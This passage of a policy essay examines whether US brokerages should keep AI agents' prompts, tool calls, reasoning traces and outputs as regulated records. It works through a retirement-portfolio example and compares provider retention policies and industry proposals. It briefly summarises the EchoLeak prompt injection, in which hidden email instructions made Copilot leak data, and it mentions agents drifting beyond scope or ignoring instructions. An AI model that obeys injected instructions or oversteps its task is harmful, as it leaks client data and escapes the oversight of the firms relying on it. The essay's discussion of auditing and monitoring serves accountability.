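# Should AI agents' prompts, tool calls and reasoning be kept as regulated records?

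## What an AI agent leaves behind, and what makes a record regulated

US financial firms must keep many of the documents their business produces. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must store its business emails and chat messages for years and hand them over when a regulator asks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, supervises broker-dealers. So does the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation under SEC oversight that writes and enforces rules for its member broker-dealers.

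These firms have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent produces a lot of text as it works, most of which never reaches a customer. Some of it looks like the correspondence that firms already archive, but much of it is more like the scratch paper an employee would throw away. It is an open question whether the law should make firms keep this text, and how much of it.

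A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to FINRA's oversight report for 2027, as summarised in Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026). The figure counts firms, not agents, so a brokerage that uses a chatbot to shorten research notes counts the same as one whose agents deal with clients. It also misses any use that firms don't know about. Such use probably exists. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advises firms to offer staff approved AI tools to reduce "off-channel" use.

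FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its report for 2026, as Debevoise noted. The 2027 edition goes further and, according to Almazora, warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors, and that "limited auditability" can make the risks worse. FINRA suggests safeguards including detailed activity logs and keeping agents out of trading and payment systems.

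### One run at a brokerage

Suppose a client has $400,000 with a brokerage, four fifths in a stock fund and the rest in bonds. The client has given the firm written authority to choose trades, and now types into the firm's app, "I retire in three years and want less risk." The firm bought its AI agent from a vendor whose software sends requests to a model that belongs to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

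The software first assembles a prompt from the client's sentence, a system prompt and a description of the available tools. The system prompt holds the standing instructions for every run, such as buying only funds on the approved list. The model can't open the account itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a request for the software to look up the account. The software does so and returns the result. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a technical documentation page for its Claude models, describes this as a pause in which the model stops partway through its response, waits for the outside information, then continues the same response. The model can also reason between calls.

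In this run, the agent repeats the loop several times. It reads the account and the client's profile, and fetches the firm's guidance on portfolios for people near retirement. It writes a page or two of reasoning, comparing a sale of $40,000 of the stock fund with a sale of $80,000, and chooses the larger amount. It asks a market-data service for two prices and drafts a message explaining the change to the client. A licensed representative of the firm reads the draft and the proposed trades and clicks "approve". The agent then sends the message and places two orders, one to sell 800 shares of the stock fund at about $100 and one to buy 1,600 shares of a short-term bond fund at about $50. The account now has 60% in stocks, down from 80%.

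An agent that places orders goes further than FINRA's suggestions allow for, but it is a useful example because it leaves behind every kind of item whose retention is disputed.

| Item | In this run | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as the limit to approved funds | The vendor, the firm, or each its own part |
| User prompt | The client's sentence about retirement | The firm |
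| Retrieved documents | Account holdings, client profile, guidance on retirement portfolios | The firm, though perhaps only in a later version |
| Reasoning trace | The comparison of $40,000 with $80,000 | The model provider, for as long as it keeps it; the firm may get a summary |
| Tool calls and their parameters | Requests for holdings and prices; two orders with fund, side and quantity | The vendor; the firm's order system also has the orders |
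| Tool results | Holdings, two prices, two trade confirmations | The vendor; the firm and the price supplier have their own copies |
| Output | The message, as draft and as sent | The firm has the sent version; the vendor may have the draft |
| Model version | The exact model that answered | The vendor's log and the provider |
| Human approval | The representative's click, with name and time | The firm, or the vendor if the click happened on its screen |

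The right-hand column depends on contracts and on where the software runs. A brokerage that builds its own agent takes on everything the table assigns to the vendor. If there is a vendor, its servers are the only place that nearly the whole run passes through, because the software there assembles each prompt and carries out or forwards each tool call. The brokerage's contract determines how much of this it can see.

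A firm can easily lose some of the entries even if it means to keep them. The guidance on retirement portfolios will still be on the firm's system in two years, but perhaps in a revised version that the agent never read. OpenAI lists some of its models by dated snapshot, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so a log that gives only "GPT-5.5" does not show which snapshot answered. *Your data*, OpenAI's documentation on storage, says that data a model sends to a third party's tool server falls under that third party's retention policy. If the market-data service in the example runs such a server, the service decides how long to keep its copy of the price query.

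### How long the provider keeps its copy

Model providers store some of the data they process, mainly to catch misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its main interface for developers also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and its interface specifically for agents keeps agents' data until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

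According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps none of the prompts and outputs that pass through its developer interface, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series. If a customer runs agents on Anthropic's hosted service, Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. It can keep material flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years.

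If a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company may also keep a record. Google Cloud normally logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when a customer uses Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra through it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a mode that writes no request or response data to durable storage. In that mode, AWS blocks calls to any model that requires retention.

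The two leading providers disagreed openly over this in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that it needed the 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI announced a system that would look for the same patterns without the company holding readable customer data. Anthropic has since relaxed its position. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scheme, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The 30-day rule remains the default, and Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* lists the new scheme as an example of an authorised exception.

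The provider does not keep these records for the brokerage. Its copy of the retirement run will usually be deleted within a month, if one was made at all, and providers are increasingly leaving storage to the customer. Anthropic does keep something closer to an archive for organisations whose staff use its own apps. By default, it stores transcripts of sessions on employees' machines, in programs such as its coding agent Claude Code, for six years, and organisations can retrieve them through a compliance interface. That archive does not cover the brokerage's agent, which calls the model through a vendor's software. For the run to be available in three years, the brokerage or its vendor has to save it.

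### What the firm receives of the reasoning

Saving works for most items in the table, but not for the reasoning trace, because the main providers don't share it.

Anthropic's position is the most fully documented. Developers can see only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a different model. Anthropic says that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought". On the newer models, up to and including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is off by default, so the developer gets an empty field unless the software requests the summary. A request for the model to print its reasoning in the answer instead may be refused. Every block of reasoning comes with a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The software sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from where it left off.

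OpenAI follows much the same pattern for models up to GPT-6.2. It does not expose the raw reasoning, supplies a summary only if the developer asks, and returns the reasoning in encrypted form when the customer has chosen not to store responses. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes an encrypted signature on every step of thought and an optional summary that is off by default. Part of the motive is commercial. OpenAI removes reasoning that is moved to another organisation's account, which it says is to guard against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on a stronger model's output.

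In the blog post *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code had saved on his computer. He found a 600-character signature and no text, which he says is "worth knowing before you promise anyone an audit trail".

So a brokerage could archive every signature from the retirement run and hold a full copy of the reasoning without being able to read it. Signatures are designed for continuing a conversation, not for long-term storage, and only certain models can use a given block. With Fable 5.2 and some other recent models, Anthropic also restricts each block to the account that produced it, which in this example is the vendor's, and accounts linked to it. The firm does know roughly how much reasoning it is missing, because providers bill for all of it, including the part they withhold.

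With the summary switched on, the firm might have a sentence such as "Compared two trade sizes and chose the larger given the three-year horizon." A client who lost money would most want to see the page or two in which the agent weighed $40,000 against $80,000, which is the item the firm is least likely to have. A firm that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines does not have this problem, because all the text the model writes is on those machines.

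### What turns a document into a regulated record

A log is not automatically a regulated record. The vendor's engineers might keep every tool call to find faults, then delete them all to free up disk space. FINRA's suggestion that firms keep detailed activity logs doesn't by itself make those logs regulated records. The suggestion appears in the 2026 edition of FINRA's oversight report, which FINRA described as a "library of information" for firms, and it is not binding. Five duties distinguish a regulated record from an ordinary log.

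A document is a regulated record only if the firm is obliged to create it, or to keep it once it exists. Securities rules impose both duties. A broker-dealer must write down the details of each customer order, whereas its duty to keep emails applies only to emails that somebody wrote. The two fund orders in the example fall under the duty to create, and the message to the client falls under the duty to keep. Which duty, if either, covers the tool calls and the reasoning depends on how one reads rules that regulators wrote with human correspondence in mind.

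A regulated record also has a fixed retention period, which SEC Rule 17a-4 sets at three years for a broker-dealer's business communications. Thirty days of a provider's abuse logs would cover less than 3% of that period.

The law also requires records to be stored so that nobody can alter or delete them unnoticed before the retention period ends. Ordinary software logs lack this protection, and many automatically overwrite old entries.

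The firm also has to produce the record on demand. When an examiner asks for a client's emails, the brokerage searches one archive. To reconstruct the retirement run, the brokerage would need the vendor's tool calls, the version of the guidance the agent read and records from its own order system, all matched by account and time. If the examiner wanted the full reasoning, it would also need the model provider's cooperation.

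The last duty is supervision, which means that someone at the firm reads at least part of what it keeps. FINRA's rules require members to review their staff's correspondence with the public, so the archive is useful before anything goes wrong. The representative in the example supervised in a sense, since she read the message and the trades before she clicked, but she did not read the steps that produced them. OpenAI estimates that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Twenty thousand tokens are therefore about 15,000 words, which would take about an hour to read for one client's request.

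## The case for keeping everything and the case for keeping little

By July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had written a retention rule specifically for AI, according to a panel of lawyers and compliance executives in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The SEC may soon change its general record rules, since its 2026 agenda includes proposals to amend those for broker-dealers and for investment advisers. The law firm Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) lists October 2026 as the expected date for both proposals, but adds that most practitioners don't take such dates seriously. Neither proposal had appeared by early December.

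Neither camp has directly answered the other's best points, because they have mostly written for different audiences. People who want full logs tend to come from AI safety research, and they have written for AI developers and governments in general. People who want fewer records tend to represent financial firms. They have written to the SEC, mainly about emails and text messages, with AI as one item on a longer list.

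### Finding out what went wrong

Suppose stocks rise sharply in the year after the retirement run, and the client complains that the agent sold too much. The order records show a sale of 800 shares, but not why the agent chose $80,000 over $40,000. The firm's guidance might have recommended 60% in stocks for everyone within three years of retirement. The client's profile might have held a risk score from ten years ago. Or the agent might have read both documents correctly and still made a poor choice. The order record would be the same in all three cases, though the firm would need to fix something different in each.

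*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses this kind of problem with an approach borrowed from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to poor supervision and bad company practice. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague instruction, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misreading a document. In the retirement run, the crude guidance and the old risk score would be contextual factors, and the poor choice would be a cognitive error.

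Ezell and colleagues then match each item in a log to the causes it can help reveal. The user's prompt and the retrieved documents help reveal only contextual factors, and the system prompt only system factors. The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions help reveal all three groups of causes. If that is right, a firm that receives no readable reasoning lacks one of the most useful items in the log. Ezell and colleagues concede that a trace does not always faithfully reflect the process that produced the answer, but they would still keep it.

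Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft patched the flaw after the researchers reported it. Outsiders can't tell from the published material whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues think that finding out would require the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. The same material would help show whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

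The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities with 100 or more contributors, also raises the difficulty of reconstruction (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A companion report on agents includes a principle of auditability because agents carry out long chains of actions that "may be difficult to reconstruct after the fact". Under this principle, the developer of an agent should log its inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the documents it retrieved influenced its decisions. In the retirement run, the rejected plan is the $40,000 sale. The firm that uses the agent should protect the log against tampering and set up alerts for when the agent misbehaves.

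This list is hard to meet for a vendor that gets only a summary of the reasoning. The contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies that withhold the full reasoning, although their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's own approach calls for logging intermediate reasoning only where feasible.

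Neither group of researchers asks for anything closely resembling a securities record. The auditability principle sets no retention period. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to save complete logs by default for an initial period, citing Anthropic's 30 days as an example, and to keep them longer if an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the start where harm is more likely or more serious, and their first example is an agent that helps users make financial decisions. That exception covers most of what matters for a brokerage. An attack like EchoLeak might come to light within weeks, but a client with an unsuitable portfolio may not notice until the market moves a year or two later.

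### Supervision and the choice of evidence

FINRA warned in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". It added in a blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

Supervisors of human brokers rely on a lot that nobody writes down. A branch manager overhears calls, knows which of her staff cut corners and can ask a broker to explain a trade. With an agent, she mostly has the log. If the provider updates its model and the agent begins to sell slightly too much for every client near retirement, the representative who approves the trades might see nothing odd, because each trade is defensible on its own. Somebody who compared a few hundred logs from before and after the update would be more likely to notice.

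Another argument for a retention duty is that a firm free to choose which records it keeps will tend to keep those that help it. Ezell and colleagues make a similar point about AI developers, who hold the full logs of their own incidents but have poor incentives to share some of what they find. A brokerage with no duty to keep its logs could save those of a few successful runs as examples and let the rest expire on a schedule set for innocent reasons. A retention duty removes that choice before anyone knows which runs will turn out badly.

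Firms keep data when they see a use for it. Advisers who used to delete client records after the required five years may now keep them because the data is valuable to AI systems, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026). But a log that shows an agent ignoring its instructions is useful mainly to the client's lawyer, so a firm seems to have little reason to keep it.

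Many of the people who tell financial firms to keep everything work for companies that sell archiving products. Botre (2026), a product manager at the archiving software vendor Arctera, argues in *AI Interactions Are Business Records. Are You Ready?* that prompts and responses "capture intent and rationale" that final documents may lack. Smarsh (2026), another vendor, warned of an "urgent challenge for compliance" while announcing a product that captures prompts from Anthropic's Claude Enterprise accounts. BetaNews' *Your company might be secretly recording your ChatGPT conversations* reported a finding by a third vendor, Global Relay, that the number of financial firms recording ChatGPT data had risen by 3,000 percent in a year. That percentage is a poor measure of how common the practice is, since a rise of that size would take ten firms to 310, less than 3% of the 12,000 institutions that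 Global Relay looked at.

Botre's point may still be right. The message to the retirement client explained the change in her portfolio, but the $40,000 option appeared only in the reasoning trace. It seems sensible to judge the vendors' arguments on their merits but discount their claims about urgency.

### What the industry asked the SEC for

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the leading US trade group for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, has made the most specific proposal for keeping little. Its 2025 letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, lists several kinds of material that SIFMA thinks are not communications and that firms should not have to keep, including any "inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools".

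Law firms have since summarised the list for their clients. Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025) includes the item "inputs to and outputs from AI platforms and tools", which is SIFMA's proposal, not the SEC's. Gibson Dunn thinks Atkins and two other commissioners may be receptive to the letter as a whole. It expects more resistance from others at the agency, partly because the SEC finished formally updating the broker-dealer rule as recently as October 2022.

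SIFMA says the record rules originally covered formal written communications and deliberately left out speech. As a lot of ordinary conversation moved from the telephone to text messages and chat, it argues, the rules came to cover remarks that brokers would once have made aloud. SIFMA would limit the broker-dealer rule to messages that deal substantively with the securities business, either between registered staff and customers or among registered staff. In a footnote, it says that prompts and AI outputs don't qualify because they don't pass between "natural persons" (human beings).

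The comparison with a search engine is easy to see. An employee who asks a chatbot how the tax rules treat bond funds is doing what she would once have done on Google, and few people would call her search history correspondence. Olivia Eori, a compliance consultant at the advisory firm Kroll, says many clients treat AI tools "almost as a Google search", in an interview for Smarsh's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Identifies AI as Both Opportunity and Risk*. (She thinks firms need more controls than that habit suggests, because the tools can be biased and make things up.)

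An agent's reasoning looks even more like rough notes. A human broker would have weighed $40,000 against $80,000 in her head or on a pad. Her firm would have kept the order and the message to the client, and nobody would have thought the file incomplete. On this view, it would be odd to require firms to keep more of an agent's reasoning than of a person's.

This is probably the industry's best argument, and it works well for a chatbot but less well for an agent. If the broker's trade goes wrong, a lawyer can question her under oath about what she was thinking, though her memory may be poor or self-serving. An investigator could run the agent again, but Ezell and colleagues point out that a proper reconstruction needs the same model version and runtime environment, and the complete inputs. The firm would have those inputs only if it had kept the log. The comparison also fails for tool calls.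 A request to look up an account may resemble a search, but a request to sell 800 shares is an instruction to trade with the client's money.

SIFMA seems to have had chatbots in mind. Read literally, "outputs" from an AI tool would include the message the retirement agent wrote and sent to the client, which is clearly business correspondence. The reason given in the footnote doesn't apply to that message, because a person received it.

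The draft rule text that SIFMA attached to its letter has a different problem, which is that it doesn't mention AI. Its exclusions cover things like transcripts, shared documents and emojis, so an AI exclusion would have to follow from the definition of who is communicating with whom. A message to a customer counts only if it comes from someone required to register with the broker-dealer. If a licensed representative approves and sends the agent's message, the firm would probably still have to keep it. If the agent sends it without a representative, the message might fall outside the rule, because software can't register. A firm could then reduce its record-keeping by removing the human from the process, which is presumably not what SIFMA wants.

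Under SIFMA's proposal, firms would still have to supervise their staff, and they could keep more than the rule required, but they would use their own judgment about which communications to review and retain. That discretion worries people who want a duty fixed in advance. After more than $2 billion in fines over unrecorded messages, SIFMA understandably also wants a safe harbour, so that a firm with reasonable policies would not break the rule merely by losing a message.

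In May 2026, two other trade groups supported the safe harbour in a joint letter, *IAA Supports Modernizing Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026). They were the Investment Adviser Association (IAA) and the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers. They want "technology neutral" rules and don't ask for an AI exclusion. If anything, technology neutrality is a reason not to have one.

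They complain that advisers already capture large volumes of internal messages that are often preliminary, deliberative or duplicative, and that AI adds to both the amount and the variety. They argue that keeping this much can "obscure relevant information", make the SEC's examinations less effective and give hackers more to steal. That description of internal messages also fits an agent log, which consists largely of preliminary work and repeats much of its content from one step to the next.

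### Staff who go elsewhere

A retention duty only works for tools the firm controls. According to the vendor's product page *AI activity retention*, Comma's software can capture what employees type into ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, but OpenAI offers no supported way to capture activity on consumer accounts. An employee with an awkward question can therefore use a consumer account on her own phone. The more thoroughly the firm archives its approved chatbot, the more reason she has to do this, and the firm then has no record of what she asks and no control over what client data she pastes in. Debevoise's advice to offer staff approved tools would work less well if the firm kept every idle question for three years.

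This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. The closest parallel is texting. The IAA and the ICI report that firms tried to keep business messages on recorded channels through measures including company phones, constant monitoring, signed attestations, training and discipline. Some employees used private channels anyway, which shows that it is hard to keep people on a recorded channel, but not that they left because of the recording. SIFMA's explanation is that firms have to communicate on the channels their customers use most. That reason doesn't carry over to chatbots, because a customer doesn't care which one his broker consults. But a broker can change chatbots without anyone else having to change, so she may leave an approved tool more readily than an approved phone line.

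The worry applies much more to chatbots than to agents. The retirement agent can read client accounts and place orders because the firm connected it to those systems, and an employee's personal ChatGPT account doesn't have that access. She could copy the client's holdings into it, ask for advice and type in the orders herself, but the trades would still go through the firm's systems under her name. The worry is a good reason to hesitate before archiving every question staff put to a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to exempt an agent with access to clients' money.

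### What storage would cost

SIFMA followed its letter with figures from what it calls "small informal surveys" of its members. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports that large firms keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday. Broker-dealers put their annual storage costs at $80,000 to about $37 million per firm.

SIFMA's estimate that the large firms may be keeping over a trillion communications a year is badly wrong. A firm that keeps 28 million a day keeps 7 billion over 250 working days, and it would have to keep 4 billion a day to reach a trillion. If the firm with the largest bill were also the one keeping 7 billion messages a year, it would be paying about half a cent for each.

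Of the firms that responded, 44% had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents. According to SIFMA, firms often conclude that deleting is riskier than paying for storage. A vague rule on agent logs would very likely also lead firms to save everything, whether or not the SEC intended it.

Agent logs would add to these archives, though perhaps less than expected. A run with 200,000 tokens of prompts, tool results, reasoning and output would be much longer than the one for the retirement client. At roughly four bytes per token, it would take up 0.8 megabytes. A firm whose agents carry out 10,000 such runs a day would produce 8 gigabytes daily and 2 terabytes in a year of 250 working days. With a three-year retention period, it would hold 6 terabytes at any time.

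The total depends heavily on whether the software logs the whole context at every call or only the new text. A model doesn't remember earlier calls by itself, so the software typically sends the accumulated text again each time. If a run makes 50 calls and each adds 4,000 tokens, the first call contains 4,000 tokens, the second 8,000 and the last 200,000. Together they come to 5.1 million tokens, so logging the whole context would take about 25 times as much storage as logging only the new text. The table compares the two methods at an assumed price of $100 per terabyte per month.

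| | Each new piece saved once | Whole context saved at each of 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.8 MB | about 20 MB |
| One year of runs | 2 TB | 51 TB |
| Held at any time, with three-year retention | 6 TB | 153 TB |
| Annual storage cost at the assumed price | $7,200 | about $184,000 |

Storage cost alone is a weak reason to keep few records. A real archive would cost more than these figures, because it needs backups, an index and protection against tampering, but the costs in the first column are still far below the smallest cost in SIFMA's survey. The costs in the second column are large enough for a small firm to notice, but better software can avoid most of them by saving each piece of text once and recording which calls included it.

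SIFMA also objects to an SEC rule on outside storage. A third party that stores a broker-dealer's required records, however few, must promise the SEC in writing to hand them over on request. Some cloud companies refuse because they have designed their services so that they can't see their customers' data. If the tool calls in the retirement run became required records, the vendor whose servers hold them would presumably have to make the same promise. SIFMA wants the SEC to drop the requirement, partly because the agency has rarely, if ever, used it to get documents.

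### Who would read it

Reading the records costs far more than storing them. A run of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. A firm with ten thousand such runs a day would need 100,000 hours of reading daily, or 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. If it read only one run in a hundred, it would still need 125 people.

No firm would do this, so the industry is right that most of the archive would go unread. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly warns that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk, and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

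But an archive can be useful even if nobody reads most of it. When the retirement client complains, the firm needs only one run, and it knows the account and the date. Ten hours of work is tolerable for a dispute over $80,000, and a search would shorten it. Even 20 complaints a year about the longest runs would take one person about five weeks. The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to review agent logs routinely than against a duty to keep them, and a regulator could require firms to keep logs without requiring routine review. SIFMA would leave supervision in place and reduce what firms must keep, but a supervisor can't sample logs that the firm has already deleted.

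Routine review would have to be largely automated, and FINRA seems prepared for that. PYMNTS notes that FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 already contemplates firms using generative AI to review electronic correspondence, provided they address matters such as data privacy and model reliability. In July 2026, FINRA proposed a related change for retail communications, which are written messages sent to more than 25 retail investors. A qualified principal at the firm currently has to approve most of these before use. *FINRA Could Reshape How Firms Review Retail Communications*, a blog post by the training company Quest CE, says the proposal would let firms adopt risk-based procedures for deciding which ones need approval. FINRA proposed the change partly because the volume of material is growing. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) calls the proposal one of the most significant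 modernisation efforts in this area for over a decade.

The cost of having a second model read every run looks manageable. In the example, that model would process 2 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the firm would pay $2,000 a day, or $500,000 a year. This is about 70 times the lower storage bill, but a tiny fraction of what human readers would cost. If the model flagged one run in a hundred and pointed to the suspicious passage, a person might spend ten minutes on each flagged run, and a team of two or three could keep up.

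It is much less certain whether the model would flag the right runs. AI developers already use models to flag runs in testing. Bengio and colleagues describe Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI agent tests another in realistic scenarios, then AI judges score the transcripts and pass the most worrying to human reviewers. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it too. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents while an agent is working and tries to contain and repair the damage, with robust results for coding agents. Trouble in those settings is often fairly easy to recognise, as when an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. But an unsuitable sale of a stock fund looks like any other sale, and the reviewing model would need to assess the client's circumstances at least as well as the agent did. If both models came from the same provider, they might well make the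 same mistake.

Somebody also has to check the reviewing model. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators "may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself". A brokerage could at least measure how often its reviewing model misses problems by planting faulty runs among the real ones and counting how many it caught. The model would also have only what the brokerage receives. It could compare the orders with the client's profile and the firm's guidance, but, like a human reviewer, it couldn't read the encrypted reasoning.

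## The middle position: keep what was relied on

SIFMA would exempt the inputs and outputs of AI tools whatever a firm does with them, while the safety researchers would log them all, at least for a while. A third view is that a firm should keep only what it relies on. Under this rule, the firm need not keep an exchange in which an employee asks a chatbot a question and forgets the answer, but if she pastes the answer into advice to a client, the firm has relied on it and should keep it.

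The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) is the fullest statement of this view. The US government's record-keeping agency sent the memo to federal departments on August 21. It doesn't bind brokerages, but it deals with a similar problem on a larger scale. The government had over 3.4 million AI users in May, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each wrote ten prompts a working day, agencies would have 34 million prompts a day to store, more than the 28 million communications that large firms reported to SIFMA.

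### The National Archives' test

Under the Federal Records Act, a document an agency made or received is a record only if the agency preserved it, or has reason to, as evidence of its activities or because the information is valuable. To apply this to AI, the National Archives lists six factors: whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, had it under its control, or must keep it for business or legal reasons.

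A brokerage that borrowed these factors could easily classify the message in the retirement run as a record, because it sent the message to the client and holds it in its own systems. The reasoning trace is harder to classify. The agent acted on it, but the representative never saw it, nobody circulated it, and the model provider controls the full text. The factor about business or legal reasons helps only by bringing in duties from other laws. Otherwise it is circular, since the test is meant to determine what the agency has to keep.

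The National Archives doesn't specify how many factors are enough. Qflow's *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, a blog post by a records software vendor, treats any one of four of them as sufficient. In the memo's own examples, which are stricter, a prompt is likely to be a record if somebody saved it in an agency system and either circulated it or used it for official purposes beyond personal convenience.

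Many of the examples can be paired, with the same kind of material on both sides of the line.

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One that staff save in a freedom-of-information case file | An early research question that the employee never shares or uses |
| Query result | One that staff save in an agency system and use in official business | One that nobody acts on |
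| Meeting summary | One that staff circulate, or that serves as the official account | Notes to jog the user's own memory |
| Audit trail of AI use | One that the agency extracts for an investigation | One that an employee switches on for her own convenience |

In a freedom-of-information request, the prompt can matter more than the answer. If an agency finds no documents, it may have to explain in a sworn declaration how it searched. If staff used AI for the search, the prompts are the evidence of how they searched, so the agency may decide to require them in every case file.

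The status of an audit log can change long after the software wrote it. In one of the memo's scenarios, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. The log isn't a record merely because the agency has it. The security department then suspects one employee of misusing resources, extracts her part of the log and puts it in an investigation file. That part is now a federal record, although its content is the same.

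Record status doesn't always mean long storage. The National Archives says the use of AI is secondary, so an agency keeps an AI-drafted email as long as any other email of that kind. Agencies can keep two categories of records only briefly. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it when it is no longer useful. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it as soon as the later one exists.

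The intermediary category works badly for agents because most of an agent log is text the agent used to produce the next piece of text. If a brokerage applied the category literally to the retirement run, it could delete the comparison of $40,000 with $80,000 a few seconds later, once the message to the client was written.

Other public bodies keep more. The U.S. Army (2025) told owners of its AI systems to capture the records those systems generate and to ensure that all user interactions, including prompts, are properly identified. In North Carolina, prompts are subject to the same retention schedules as other public records, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

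Steve Zansberg, a media lawyer, gives a reason for keeping prompts in *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article republished by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition. He argues that the public is entitled to see the prompt as well as the result because the prompt helps determine what the chatbot produces. If he is right, anyone who relied on the output also relied on the prompt. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies can shield their decisions from oversight by failing to create records of their AI use.

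### What firms do now

No financial regulator has adopted the National Archives' test, though many firms seem to follow a cruder version of it. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discuss their clients' practices in *AI compliance*, a podcast by the law firm Reed Smith with a guest from Smarsh. They say a firm would find it hard to argue that it needn't capture a customer's conversation with its chatbot. For internal use, Diana thinks most firms have decided "we'll take the risk".

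As a hedge, some organisations leave material from Microsoft's Copilot in their ordinary Microsoft 365 storage and set a longer retention period, so they at least have it if a regulator asks. They don't move it to "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, where nobody can change or erase a record before its retention period ends.

These firms distinguish between customers and everyone else, which is easier than applying a reliance test but leaves out a lot. For example, an internal agent that ranks bond funds for the approved list may affect thousands of portfolios though no customer sees its output.

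Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, describes firms as more cautious. He writes that they are moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and suggests they do so by default wherever customer information is involved. Both accounts are lawyers' impressions rather than surveys. They may be compatible, because Saurack relies partly on what legal advisers tell firms to do, whereas Diana says legal and compliance departments often catch up with the business only afterwards.

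Diana would keep some of the audit trail for agents in high-risk areas such as trading and investment advice, "whether it's a record or not", because the firm will probably need it to defend itself when an agent goes wrong. That need gives firms some reason to keep logs even when the law doesn't require it, at least if they expect the logs to show that they took care.

A more basic problem is that some firms don't know what their agents do, so they can't sort the logs by use. Craparo describes a client where half the users of one application turned out to be AI agents, and nobody could explain why they were there. One possible remedy is to give each agent a human manager whom the firm can ask about its work. Saurack reports that BNY, a large US bank, does this for its 134 "digital employees", each of which also has its own login.

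### A graded schedule for the retirement run

The illustrative schedule below applies the reliance test to the retirement run. Neither the SEC nor any firm has adopted it. The three-year tier uses the retention period for broker-dealers' business communications, and the six-month tier is close to the EU AI Act's minimum for certain logs.

| Item | Keep for | Reason | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|---|
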